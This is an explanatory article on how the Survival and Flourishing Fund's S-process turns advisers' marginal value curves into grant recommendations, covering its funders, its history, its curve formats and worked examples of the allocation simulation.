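# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process for recommending grants

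## The fund, its funder and its advisers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises donations to charities and companies that work on the long-term survival of humanity, mostly by trying to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The money comes from a few wealthy donors, mostly from the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, and totalled about $152 million between 2019 and 2025. SFF differs from an ordinary foundation in how it picks recipients. A panel of outside advisers, with new members each time, states in numbers how much another dollar would be worth at each applicant, and a computer simulation turns those numbers into recommended grants. SFF calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process", and calls each run a round.

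### Who recommends and who pays

On its homepage, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a website and a "virtual fund" that collects applications, has advisers evaluate them and publishes the advisers' recommendations. According to its general FAQ, SFF is not a grantmaking entity and distributes no grants (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). The donors, whom SFF calls funders, provide the money and make the final decision on every grant.

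Money for charities usually passes through a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. The donor gives the money to the charity permanently and afterwards advises it on where to send the money. SFF has such an account in its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and some recommendations go through other donor-advised funds. Grants to companies go through Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. SFC, whose main client is Tallinn, pays companies "non-dilutive" grants, for which they give up no shares. SFC also develops the software that runs the S-process and helps to organise the rounds. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, is a software engineer who joined in 2023 as a product manager.

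This division of labour affects applicants. SFF can recommend money for charities in most countries, but for companies only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, with rare exceptions. A researcher without an organisation needs a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives the grant on the researcher's behalf. SFF's lists therefore give both an "organization" and a "receiving charity". For example, the receiving charity for AI Safety Camp, a training programme, is Ashgro. SFF asks for no reports because it doesn't pay the grants itself, but whoever sends the money may ask for them.

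### Tallinn and his priorities

Tallinn co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and was a founding engineer of Skype. He later invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies now building the most capable AI systems, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). So part of the money for restraining AI comes from a fortune that grows when AI companies do well. Liron Shapira, one of the 2026 advisers, cheerfully points out this irony in a call for applications, *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026).

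Other funders have joined Tallinn in some years. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb took part in 2020 and 2021, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) named the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn helped to found, as a second funder for the latter half of 2023. Tallinn was the only funder in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him for the main round.

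Tallinn publishes a list of what he would like to see funded, which Shapira summarises for applicants. The risk that AI causes human extinction comes first, and Tallinn divides the work against it into restrictive and constructive efforts. Restrictive efforts would slow or control the development of AI through certificates for large data centres, speed limits on training runs, liability laws, committees with a veto over large deployments, and a global off switch. Constructive efforts are meant to improve the outcome, since powerful AI may arrive anyway, for instance through safety guarantees that people can read and check, or chips that shut themselves down under set conditions. The constructive list also includes "protective moralities", ethical ideas that might lead an AI beyond human control to treat people well.

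The advisers, whom SFF calls recommenders, don't have to follow the list. SFF gives the priorities a "guiding role" and says recommenders will sometimes support work outside them, as they did in 2025. Recommenders allotted $34.33 million that year. About $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), and the rest went to biosecurity, fertility, longevity and many other causes.

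The recommenders are not, however, independent of Tallinn's views. SFF and the funders together draw up the list of candidate recommenders. During a round, the funder also enters numbers for how far to defer to each recommender. In 2025 the process also let Tallinn adjust the final amounts (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Recommenders can ignore Tallinn's priorities, but he can then let them direct less money.

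### Origin and growth

SFF began in 2019 with a grant of roughly $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports research on dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Tallinn had given BERI the money. Andrew Critch, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former algorithmic trader, co-founded BERI and then set up SFF with Tallinn's support. *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* credits the process to Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong.

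The designers belong to the same small community as the applicants. SFF lists $898,000 for Critch's research at Berkeley in the first round of 2021, and Lightcone Infrastructure regularly receives grants.

The sums have grown a great deal, but unevenly. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* preserves a February 2026 copy of SFF's homepage, which gives a total for each year. The right-hand column below adds up the rounds in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and the 2025 figure comes from that year's own announcement.

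| Year | SFF's total for the year ($ million) | Sum of the announced rounds ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2020 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 20 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 16 | 18.1 |
| 2023 | 33 | 42.3 |
| 2024 | 41 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 35 | 34.9 |

The two columns differ most in 2023 and 2024. The 2023 rounds include $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme, which SFF counted in its announcement at Tallinn's request. Without that money the rounds come to $32.7 million, and the gap closes. In 2024 the rounds' total is the smaller figure, and about $17 million seems to have been granted outside the two rounds. Much of that probably came through the Initiative Committee, which SFF started that year. The committee is a small group of Tallinn, SFF's advisers and a few anonymous voters, and it makes grants without waiting for applications. If so, the S-process accounted for little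 more than half of the funding SFF organised in 2024, its largest year up to 2025.

Tallinn also gives money outside SFF. He reports in *Jaan Tallinn’s 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, compared with SFF's total of $41 million.

The 2026 Main Round exceeded the total for any previous year. SFF expects $63.64 million to be paid out, after estimating $14–28 million in advance. Every round from the second half of 2022 up to this one ended above SFF's published estimate. Funders are evidently not bound by the estimates and can spend more if they like what the recommenders have found.

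In July 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that offers a version of the S-process to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been a recommender four times, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that SFF's core process has stayed the same since 2021, apart from a preliminary screening of applications.

### A donor with too many advisers

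The S-process lets a donor delegate the judging of grant applications. This makes sense because someone who wants to give away tens of millions of dollars a year is usually busy, and usually made the money in another field. Applicants also have a strong incentive to oversell themselves. Even after screening, the 2026 round had more than 200 applications, which Mowshowitz found too many for a recommender to keep in mind at once. Mowshowitz also worries that ordinary friendship and honest conversation become difficult for new donors once people know they have money to give.

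Suppose the donor trusts five advisers and they disagree. If the donor asks them to settle on a common list, they will probably choose proposals nobody minds, and an unusual proposal that one adviser understands well and the other four find odd will tend to drop out. Giving the whole budget to the best adviser would save some odd proposals, but the grants would then reflect that person's blind spots and make no use of what the other four know. Letting each adviser spend a fifth of the budget is better, but two advisers may both pay in full for the same project, or each may hold back in the hope that the other will pay.

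In the S-process, each recommender directs a share of the money by their own judgement, and the simulation keeps track of what the others have already given.

Recommenders' funding recommendations differ widely. In 2025, SFF ran three panels in parallel: a Main Track of six recommenders, and a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track of three each. The Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, while the Main Track recommended $46,000 and the Fairness Track nothing. SecureBio, which works against engineered pandemics, received $754,000, all of it from the Main Track. A small recommendation doesn't necessarily reflect a low opinion, since a panel has less reason to support a group whose needs another panel has already met. Still, a committee that had to reach consensus might well have given far less to both organisations.

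To combine such judgements, the process needs them in a form that a computer can compare. A ranking of the applicants from best to worst would not be enough, because it does not show how the value of more money changes with the amount an applicant already has. Economists call the value of one more unit, given what a person already has, its marginal value. On a cold night, the first blanket helps a great deal, the second helps noticeably, and the sixth does not help. Someone with three blankets and bare feet should buy socks next, even though blankets matter more than socks overall.

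A recommender may think one research group is the best in the field and still want the next $100,000 to go elsewhere, because the group can already pay the people it most needs. A ranking or a single score for each applicant would lose that information, so SFF asks recommenders for a curve that gives the value of the next dollar at every level of funding.

SFF also describes its approach as hits-based giving, which means backing many projects that will probably achieve little for the sake of a few that may achieve a great deal. Like a venture capitalist, a donor who gives this way judges the whole collection of grants by its rare successes. The approach suits a process in which one convinced recommender can fund a project that doesn't interest the others. It also makes the results depend heavily on who is on the panel. SFF tells applicants that the outcome varies with the reviewers, and that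 a project that fails in one round may do better with the next set.

### The process in five steps

A round takes six to eight months from announcement to published recommendations. The details change from year to year, so this outline follows the 2025 announcement and the rules that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) issued for the following round.

1. Organisations apply through a form that stays open all year. People called Speculators, each with a budget for fast grants, look at the applications first. One of their Speculation Grants guarantees an application a place in the round, and more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one.
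2. The recommenders read the applications, or at least skim them, and enter in the S-process app a curve for each organisation they evaluate.
3. Over a series of meetings they discuss the applicants with one another and revise their curves. The funder enters a similar set of curves about the recommenders, to express how much money each of them should direct.
4. The app simulates the spending. The recommenders take turns, and at each turn some money goes to the organisation where that recommender's curve puts the highest value on the next dollar.
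5. The funder looks at the resulting amounts, makes any last adjustments and decides what to pay. SFF publishes the list, and the donor-advised funds and SFC send the money after their own legal checks. Part of it may take the form of Matching Pledges, which a recipient collects only by raising money from other donors.

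## How recommenders state what the next dollar is worth

Recommenders enter a marginal value curve for each organisation. The horizontal axis shows the money the organisation has already received, and the curve's height shows the value of the next dollar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has called this curve both a "marginal value function" and a "marginal utility function" in its announcements.

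When an organisation's curve is falling but still above zero, more money increases the total good it does, but by less with each dollar. The height of the curve at a given amount is the slope of the total, and the area under the curve up to that amount is the total good done with it.

A tool made for applicants, separate from SFF's app, lets them plot how much of their project's potential they would reach with each amount of money. Such a plot can be converted into a marginal value curve. In the sample figures in plex's *Show funders your utility function over money*, a project reaches 46% of its potential with $18,960, 57% with $30,280 and 76% with $66,110. It therefore gains about 2.4 percentage points per $1,000 up to the first sum, about 1.0 between the first and second, and about 0.5 between the second and third. Plotting those rates against funding gives a marginal value curve that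 descends in steps.

SFF's app doesn't let a curve rise. The simulation always puts the next dollar where it is worth most, so if a curve began low and rose later, the low value of the first dollars would keep the organisation from getting any money, even though later dollars would be worth more.

### The three settings of 2021

In 2021, recommenders shaped each organisation's curve with three settings and couldn't draw it freely. The first-dollar value was the curve's height at zero funding, and the last useful dollar was the funding amount at which the curve reached zero. The third setting, concavity, bent the line between those two points.

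A recommender who left the concavity alone got a straight line. If v is the first-dollar value and c the last useful dollar, the value of the next dollar after an organisation has received x dollars is

m(x) = v(1 − x/c)

for any x up to c, and zero beyond it. Take an organisation with a first-dollar value of 10 and a last useful dollar of $200,000. After $50,000 the next dollar is worth 7.5, and after $100,000 it is worth 5.

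Organisations rarely receive the full c, because at some point the money would do more good elsewhere. The value of the next dollar at that point is the cut-off. If the cut-off is half of v, the organisation with c = $200,000 receives $100,000, and one with the same v and c = $400,000 receives $200,000. In general, if the cut-off λ is less than v, an organisation receives c(1 − λ/v).

A recommender could use concavity to make the line bulge upwards, so that the value stayed high for longer and then dropped steeply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's page on the S-process gives no formula for this bend and refers readers to a recorded presentation. A simple formula with the same behaviour is m(x) = v(1 − (x/c)^k), where a larger k makes the bulge stronger and k = 1 gives the straight line. With k = 2 and a cut-off of half of v, the organisation with c = $200,000 receives about $141,000, compared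 with $100,000 with the straight line.

### Heights without a unit

The heights have no unit. A recommender could give the best applicant a first-dollar value of 10 or 1,000. As long as every other height was scaled in proportion, the same organisation would come first at every turn and the grants would not change. A rating of 7 for a research group therefore means nothing on its own, and one recommender's 7 cannot be meaningfully compared with another's 9.

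For a recommender's own share of the money, the curves serve only to put successive amounts in order. The order might begin with $100,000 for one group, continue with $50,000 for a second and then return to the first for another $30,000. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023), the call for applications to the related programme that Habryka ran, describes each evaluator's task as specifying the best order in which to give the projects money, with the curves as a graphical tool for doing so. Habryka gives the same account of SFF's recommenders in a recorded conversation, Austin Chen's *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026). The order has to cover a wide range of sums because a recommender doesn't know in advance how much money the funder will let them direct or which of their favourites somebody else will fund first.

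Writing out such an order by hand would be impractical, because a hundred applicants who could each use $500,000 make 50,000 parcels of $1,000. Drawing a hundred curves is still a lot of work, but a recommender can draw them one at a time and the app can work out the order.

### Keeping the money

Recommenders also give a curve to "hold", a virtual organisation that SFF adds to represent keeping money for later rounds. Whenever hold has the highest next-dollar value on a recommender's list, that recommender's money goes back to the funder.

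Hold therefore sets the minimum value a dollar must have for a recommender to grant it. Suppose a recommender thinks a dollar kept for later is worth 5, more or less regardless of how many are kept. The organisation with a first-dollar value of 10 and a last useful dollar of $200,000 gets no more than $100,000 from this recommender, even if plenty of money is left. If the recommender lowers hold to 2, the organisation can get up to $160,000.

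To set hold, a recommender has to guess how good the applicants will be in later rounds and how well a different panel will choose among them. The recommender also has to consider urgency. Mowshowitz found few good opportunities in 2021 and was comfortable with waiting. By Mowshowitz's account, any one of that year's recommenders would have returned a substantial part of the money if given the whole budget, but together they found uses for nearly all of it because each had a somewhat different list of organisations above hold.

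Three years later, Mowshowitz had changed position. *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Mowshowitz, 2024) argues that donors in fields related to AI should now spend much more aggressively, because very capable AI might arrive soon and governments would shortly settle much of their approach to regulating it. The fund also received more than twice as many applications as in 2021, and they were better. In terms of the curves, the value of holding money had fallen, and competition between applicants now set the cut-off.

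### Why it paid to ask for more

After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz published advice on how to do well in the S-process, and near the top of the list was to ask for lots of money. Part of the reason was anchoring, since a recommender who has to enter a last useful dollar will tend to start from the sum in the application. The straight line also favored large requests, and would have done so even if recommenders had not anchored on that sum.

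Suppose two groups would do equally good work with their first $100,000. One asks for $200,000 and the other for $400,000, and the recommender enters those figures as their last useful dollars. After each has received $100,000, the first group's line has dropped to half its starting height, while the second's is still at three-quarters. The second group's first $100,000 therefore comes earlier in the funding order, even though the groups differ only in what they say they would do with further money, which they may not receive.

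An applicant with modest needs is also hard to fund in full. If an organisation has good uses for exactly $200,000 and a recommender enters that as the last useful dollar, the organisation will receive less, because the line is close to zero for the last few thousand. The recommender could enter $400,000 instead, perhaps reasoning that the organisation would then not need to raise money next year. If the cut-off is half of v, the organisation gets the intended $200,000, but if the cut-off is a fifth of v, it gets $320,000.

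The formula also explains Mowshowitz's stranger observation that convincing a recommender you could spend a lot could matter far more than exciting them. For a given cut-off, doubling c, the last useful dollar, always doubles the grant. Doubling v, the value of the first dollar, adds less when money is plentiful and the cut-off is low. If the cut-off is half of the original v, doubling v raises the grant from 50% of c to 75%. If it is a tenth, the grant rises only from 90% to 95%. Doubling c raises the grant more than doubling v whenever the cut-off is below two-thirds of the original v. That was probably the case for most organisations that passed at all in a round like that of 2021, when recommenders were running out of things to fund.

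None of this would be a fault if the last useful dollar were always an honest estimate, because an organisation that can use $400,000 well does have a flatter curve than one that can use $200,000, and it should get more. But a straight line makes the value of the second $50,000 depend on what the organisation might do with the eighth, and the two are often unrelated.

### Curves made of straight segments

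SFF was planning a more flexible input in 2021, and by 2024 recommenders could build a curve from several straight segments. Mowshowitz describes the new format as "a set of linear equations." His example is a charity called Acme that should get $100,000 with very high priority and little or nothing beyond that. Under the old format, a request for $500,000 would almost inevitably have made Acme's first $100,000 easier to get.

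The table below works through this example with a first-dollar value of 10. The segmented curve in the last row falls from 10 to 9 over the first $100,000, drops to 1 over the next $10,000, and then slopes down to zero at $500,000. The strongly bent curve uses the earlier formula with k = 50.

| Curve for Acme | Grant if the cut-off is 8 | Grant if the cut-off is 5 | Grant if the cut-off is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
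| Straight line, last useful dollar $100,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Straight line, last useful dollar $500,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| Strongly bent, last useful dollar $100,000 | $97,000 | $99,000 | $100,000 |
| Segments, with a steep drop after $100,000 | $101,000 | $105,000 | $109,000 |

Either straight line would give Acme about $100,000 only by luck. The segmented curve gives Acme about that much at each of these cut-offs, and still lets the recommender show that they think further money would do a little good.

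The format also suits cases where the reason to limit a grant lies outside the organisation. In 2024 Mowshowitz thought very highly of METR, which tests what the most advanced AI models can do. But METR's budget was growing larger than SFF's own, and other donors knew how good its work was. So Mowshowitz put a fair amount of value on a small contribution, as a sign of endorsement, and much less on a large one. METR could have used more money, but so could groups that had no other donors to turn to. With a straight line, a recommender could have expressed this view only by implying that METR had little use for money.

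Mowshowitz thinks the change reduced the reward for large requests but didn't end it. In 2024 they guessed that asking for more was still the right choice on average, but that it "definitely actively backfired with at least one recommender". Many applicants seemed to have taken the earlier advice, and some asked for far more than they had ever spent. Mowshowitz went through the list again just to correct for this, trying to reward modest requests and looking at whether each applicant wanted full or partial funding, for how long, and how fast it planned to grow.

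It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the segments. Money was much scarcer relative to good applications in 2024, and a higher cut-off makes the last useful dollar matter less even on a straight line. Recommenders also had three years' warning of the problem. The new format removes only the geometric part of that problem. A recommender might place the steep drop at $300,000 after reading a request for $500,000, but at $150,000 if the request had been for $200,000, which would still reward the larger request.

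### Thresholds and forced amounts

Some plans are worth little until they have enough money. If a conference costs $150,000, the first $75,000 may achieve nothing on its own. The true curve would stay near zero for most of its length and rise sharply at the end, which the app doesn't allow. Plex's tool for applicants can represent such a plan because it plots total impact, which can stay flat and then jump without ever falling.

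In SFF's app, a recommender can best approximate the value of a conference that needs the full $150,000 by drawing a flat curve at its average value per dollar, with a drop at $150,000. This usually works, because the conference gets all its money if the average is above the cut-off and none if it is below. But if a recommender's money runs out partway along the flat stretch, the organisers get only part of what they need. In rounds where funders can adjust the final amounts, a person can still catch this.

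Some thresholds are milder. Mowshowitz pointed out in 2021 that a typical applicant has clear uses for a first sum and could spend a second sum but doesn't need it, with a real change in the value of the next dollar between the two. A single straight line or smooth bend can't show that change, but a curve with several segments can, as long as the value falls at that point rather than rises.

The 2021 recommenders could work around their format, as the third row of the table shows. If they set the concavity to an extreme, the curve stayed high almost to the last useful dollar and then dropped sharply, so the organisation got nearly the chosen sum whatever the cut-off was. Mowshowitz considered this a hack, and rather dishonest for anyone who takes the numbers seriously, because the recommender has picked the grant first and then invented a curve that produces it.

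The objection seems too strong for a case like the conference, where a cliff fairly describes the facts. It is stronger when the recommender just has a round figure in mind. Segments make a cliff easier to draw, and nobody can tell from the curve whether the recommender studied the budget or worked backwards from a grant. Recommenders have a reason to work backwards, because late in a round they can see roughly which grants their numbers will produce. Some of that is useful checking, since a curve that leads to an absurd grant is probably wrong. But a recommender who adjusts every curve until the grants look right is again dividing the money by instinct, which the curves were partly meant to correct.

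### Rankings entered as values

If SFF's hits-based approach is right, honest recommenders should value the first dollar to some organisations at a hundred or a thousand times the first dollar to others. According to Mowshowitz, nobody entered numbers like that in 2021. Recommenders ranked the applicants and gave them values of similar size in that order, which he attributed mostly to hedging and a wish to seem reasonable.

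Multiplying all of a recommender's heights by the same factor doesn't change the grants, but changing the ratios between them does. Suppose a recommender has $400,000 to give and two applicants, and the value of each applicant's next dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000. If their first-dollar values are 1,000 and 10, the better applicant gets about $396,000 and the other about $4,000. If the recommender enters 10 and 9 instead, the ranking is the same but the split is about $211,000 to $189,000, which gives the weaker applicant almost fifty times as much.

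Recommenders can have good reasons to enter values closer together than the true ones may be. A recommender with little evidence should be reluctant to rate one applicant a thousand times above another, because the highest scores will partly reflect lucky impressions. Evidence is often limited; in 2024, Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to evaluate and read most of them once. Even the closer investigations mostly consisted of 30 to 60 minutes on the phone, with few chances to do more. The gaps also narrow when other donors have already funded the best work at a famous group. These reasons justify a narrower spread than the one between the best and worst projects in hindsight, but they hardly justify a list on which no applicant is even ten times better than another, especially when some are long shots at something enormous and others offer small, dependable benefits.

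Segmented curves help a recommender who notices the problem. The recommender can keep the strongest applicant's curve above everyone else's for its first $300,000, which gives the right order without writing down a value of a thousand. But recommenders seem to have kept the habit of ranking after the old format ended. Mowshowitz describes ranking everyone in 2024 and putting most organisations in the middle.

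Those middling values still direct some money, because SFF also runs a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated panel member that spends according to the average of all the recommenders' curves. It recommended $3.58 million in 2025. Mowshowitz gave this averaging as the reason for evaluating even organisations with almost no chance of money from his own share. To take an average, SFF has to put the recommenders' numbers on a common scale, which the rest of the process doesn't need. SFF says only that the average is weighted to give each recommender equal influence.

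When the recommenders' values are averaged, the spread of one recommender's numbers can also change which organisation is funded first. Suppose, for illustration, that SFF rescaled each list so that its highest first-dollar value was 1. One recommender thinks organisation A is a hundred times better than B, and another gives A 8 and B 10. After rescaling, the average first-dollar value is 0.9 for A and about 0.5 for B, so the simulated recommender funds A first. If the first recommender instead expresses the same opinion as 10 for A and 9 for B, A's average stays at 0.9 but B's rises to 0.95, and the first dollar goes to B.

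## How the simulation turns the curves into grants

The simulation uses two layers of curves. Each recommender draws a curve for every organisation they evaluate, and the funder draws one for every recommender. On the funder's curves, the horizontal axis shows how much money a recommender has already directed, and the height shows how much the funder values letting that person direct the next dollar.

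### How much each recommender directs

The funder's curves fall because recommenders work down a list, even though the funder's trust in them doesn't usually decline as they direct more money. A recommender's first $100,000 goes to the proposals they like best, and a few million dollars later the money is reaching proposals they only slightly prefer to waiting. Eventually the funder would rather pay for the second-best recommender's first choice than for the best recommender's fortieth. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes this as an order in which money goes to Alice until her recommendations are only as good as Bob's, then to both until theirs are only as good as Carol's.

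Suppose a funder has $100,000 and two recommenders, A and B. The funder values A's first dollar at 10 and B's at 5, and for each recommender the value of a further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000. The first $50,000 goes to A, because A's line stays above 5 until that point. The remaining $50,000 is divided between them, so A directs about $67,000 in total and B about $33,000.

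Real gaps between recommenders have been similar in size. In the 2021 round that gave out $9.6 million, the recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least. The ratio was about three if we include money that recommenders returned to the funder through "hold". The recommender with the largest share must therefore have returned at least roughly a third of it.

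According to *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a critique by one of that year's recommenders, the funder settles the total budget and each recommender's share of it only at the end, and until then even the recommenders have little sense of what each applicant will get. Another essay, *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, describes the recommenders' task as saying what they would do with every possible budget and then competing to convince the funder.

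The funder can try out a different division without asking anybody for a new opinion. The app can simulate what SFF calls "counterfactual delegation scenarios". For example, the funder can raise one recommender's curve, look at the new grants and then lower the curve again. SFF also reused the 2025 curves to show other donors what they might fund next. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* describes a rerun of the simulation with another $5 million in the budget.

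However, *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* predicts that competition for the funder's trust will lead recommenders to tell the funder what the funder wants to hear and to favour grants that will look good on inspection. They would probably do this more than a foundation's staff would, because the funder is closer and the rivalry more obvious. In a reply that the essay quotes, Habryka argues that a foundation's staff protect one another in front of the funder because they share a reputation, while recommenders with different worldviews criticise each other's evaluations.

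That criticism only helps a funder who follows it, which SFF's funder can do by reading the recommenders' notes and watching recordings of their discussions. For his own platform, Habryka suggests that funders who don't already trust an evaluator set aside about 10 hours for this, compared with about 50 for choosing organisations directly. Without that time, a funder has to judge evaluators mostly by reputation and charm.

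### Taking turns

Once both layers are in place, the simulation spends the money in steps of $1,000. It finds the recommender whose next dollar the funder values most, then the organisation whose next dollar that recommender values most, and credits the organisation with $1,000. In pseudocode:

```
received[org] = 0 for every organisation, including "hold"
directed[rec] = 0 for every recommender

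repeat until the budget runs out:
    rec = recommender with the highest funder_curve[rec] at directed[rec]
    org = organisation with the highest curve[rec, org] at received[org]
    received[org] = received[org] + 1000
    directed[rec] = directed[rec] + 1000
```

The third line of the loop is important because each organisation has only one running total. Every gift therefore moves the organisation along everyone's curve, including the curves of recommenders who gave it nothing. This prevents two people from paying for the same thing.

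The steps need to be small. If each step were $50,000, a recommender with $50,000 to direct would give all of it to one organisation, however quickly the value of additional money fell. Allocating the $34.33 million of 2025 in $1,000 steps takes more than 34,000 steps, which a computer can handle easily.

For a worked example, take the same two recommenders, but let the funder trust them equally, so that they alternate and each directs $50,000. Three organisations have applied. All the curves are straight lines that reach zero at $100,000, and these are the first-dollar values:

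| Recommender | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 10 |

A starts by giving to X, and B starts by giving to Z. The next table shows where the money goes and how much each recommender values the next dollar at the two organisations they care about.

| Turns each | X has | Y has | Z has | A's next dollar (X, Y) | B's next dollar (X, Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | 10, 6 | 8, 10 |
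| 20 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | 8, 6 | 6.4, 8 |
| 40 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 | 6, 6 | 4.8, 6 |
| 50 | $44,000 | $6,000 | $50,000 | 5.6, 5.6 | 4.5, 5 |

After 20 turns, B's value for X has dropped from 8 to 6.4, although B has given X nothing. After 40 turns, A is indifferent between X and Y and divides the last $10,000 between them. B gives only to Z throughout, because A's gifts keep lowering B's value for X. The grants come to about $44,000 for X, $6,000 for Y and $50,000 for Z.

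SFF's app shows recommenders the allocation on a graph. A line sweeps down from the highest value, and the app shades the money allocated along the way. A separate flow diagram traces the money from the funder through each recommender to the organisations.

When the funder prefers A, with first-dollar values of 10 for A and 5 for B, A directs $67,000. The grants are $50,000 for X, $17,000 for Y and $33,000 for Z, roughly as one would expect. If the funder instead prefers B by the same margin, the grants are $44,000 for X, $6,000 for Y and $50,000 for Z. These are the same as with equal shares, so B gains nothing from directing twice as much as A. This happens because B receives the first $50,000 before A has any money, and since nobody has funded X yet, B spends about $17,000 on it. A then has less of X to fund and has some money left for Y.

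Whether SFF's simulation has this quirk depends on who pays first, and the people who know the process best describe that differently.

### Who pays when two recommenders agree

Mowshowitz describes everyone taking turns, each giving to their own best remaining opportunity. Habryka tells former SFF recommenders that Lightcone Commons uses the same basic process, which he describes as splitting a bill. If one evaluator there wants a project to have $100,000 and another wants it to have $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

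Lightspeed Grants computed such a split through repeated refunds. Each evaluator first spent their budget as if they were the only funder. Where several had paid for the same part of an organisation's funding, each got back part of their money. For example, if four evaluators had each paid for the same $1,000, each got back $750. They then spent the refunds further down their lists, which created new overlaps and new refunds, and the calculation continued until the refunds were close to zero.

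In the worked example, A alone would give X $44,000 and Y $6,000, while B alone would give Z $33,000 and X $17,000. A and B have both paid for X's first $17,000, so each gets back about $8,000 and spends it. After a few rounds, X has about $48,000, Y $13,500 and Z $38,500.

With the same curves and budgets, Z gets $11,500 less when the recommenders share costs than when they take turns, and more than half of that money goes to Y. When they take turns, A pays for X alone. B likes X nearly as much but funds Z first, and A has already paid for X by the time B might have turned to it. When they share the cost, B covers half of X's first $23,000, which leaves A more for Y. This seems fairer to A, and it also removes the effect of who spends first.

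SFF's round announcements describe the inputs but give no formula that would show which account is right. Habryka's account probably deserves more weight on the mechanics, since he worked on the software, and "taking turns" may be a recommender's simplification. The rule may also have changed. The Lightspeed team tried many variations before settling on the refunds.

Under either rule, the simulation follows the curves exactly. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes an experienced recommender in 2026 whose curves all reached zero by $1.7 million. None of the money this recommender directed would have gone to an applicant that already had $1.7 million, however much the funder let them direct. When the critique's author objected, the recommender raised the limit for some applicants.

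The original limit may have been less strange than it sounds. A fellow recommender, who thought the story might be about them, replied that the figure made more sense in context. In 2025 only one applicant on the published list, the AI Futures Project, received more than $1.7 million in total. But recommenders had more money to direct in 2026, so the limit could matter more that year.

### Why one enthusiastic recommender is enough

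In the turn-taking version of the example, Z gets $50,000 and X gets $44,000, even though both recommenders think highly of X, with first-dollar values of 10 and 8, and only B sees any value in Z.

If B had entered zero for X instead of 8, the grants would have been the same. The 8 would have mattered if A had thought X worthless, because B would then have given X about $17,000. An applicant with two supporters may get little more than it would have got with one, because the second can leave the first to fund it.

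An applicant's chances therefore depend much more on being near the top of one recommender's list than on being fairly high on everyone's. That recommender doesn't need to persuade the others, but does need enough money from the funder to reach the applicant on their list. This is the main limit on a recommender's enthusiasm, because a funder who sees the money going to projects the funder finds hopeless can lower that recommender's curve.

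The published results are consistent with this, though they show tracks rather than individuals. In 2025, about a third of the listed applicants got their whole recommendation from a single track. The AI & Democracy Foundation, for example, received $195,000 from the three people on the Fairness Track and nothing from the nine on the other two tracks.

A decent argument for giving individuals this much power is that it funds the best things according to each of several perspectives. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* accepts that this generally seems good, though it raises several objections to the S-process. A foundation could in principle do the same, but the essay concedes that in practice bureaucracies tend towards caution and a single viewpoint.

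### What the Synthetic Mean Recommender adds

Now suppose the funder gives the whole $100,000 to a simulated person whose curves are the simple average of A's and B's. The average first-dollar values are 9 for X, 3 for Y and 5 for Z. X gets the first $44,000, at which point its next dollar is worth 5, the same as Z's first. X and Z then share the rest. The money runs out when the next dollar to either is worth about 3.2, so Y gets nothing, because its first dollar is worth only 3.

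| How the $100,000 is divided | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B take turns | $44,000 | $6,000 | $50,000 |
| A and B split the bill | $48,000 | $13,500 | $38,500 |
| Simple average of the curves | $64,000 | $0 | $36,000 |

Averaging moves the money towards the organisation that both recommenders like. It also makes a single recommender's support count for much less. If only one of two recommenders values an organisation, averaging halves the height of its curve, and with twelve recommenders, the number in 2025, the curve loses eleven-twelfths of its height. An applicant that one recommender rates at 10 and the rest rate at zero averages about 0.8, so it ranks below an applicant that all twelve rate at 1.

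If SFF divided all its money this way, it would no longer recommend most of the unusual projects. It uses the average only for the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which directed about 9% of the recommended money in 2024 and 10% in 2025.

This smaller share can fund organisations that turn-taking misses. For example, six recommenders might have $20,000 each and a different favourite, with a first-dollar value of 10, but share the same second choice, W, at 7. As before, all the lines reach zero at $100,000. After spending $20,000, each recommender still values the next dollar to their favourite at 8, so nobody funds W. On the average curves, W's first-dollar value is 7 and each favourite's is only 1.7, so a Synthetic Mean Recommender with $20,000 would give all of it to W.

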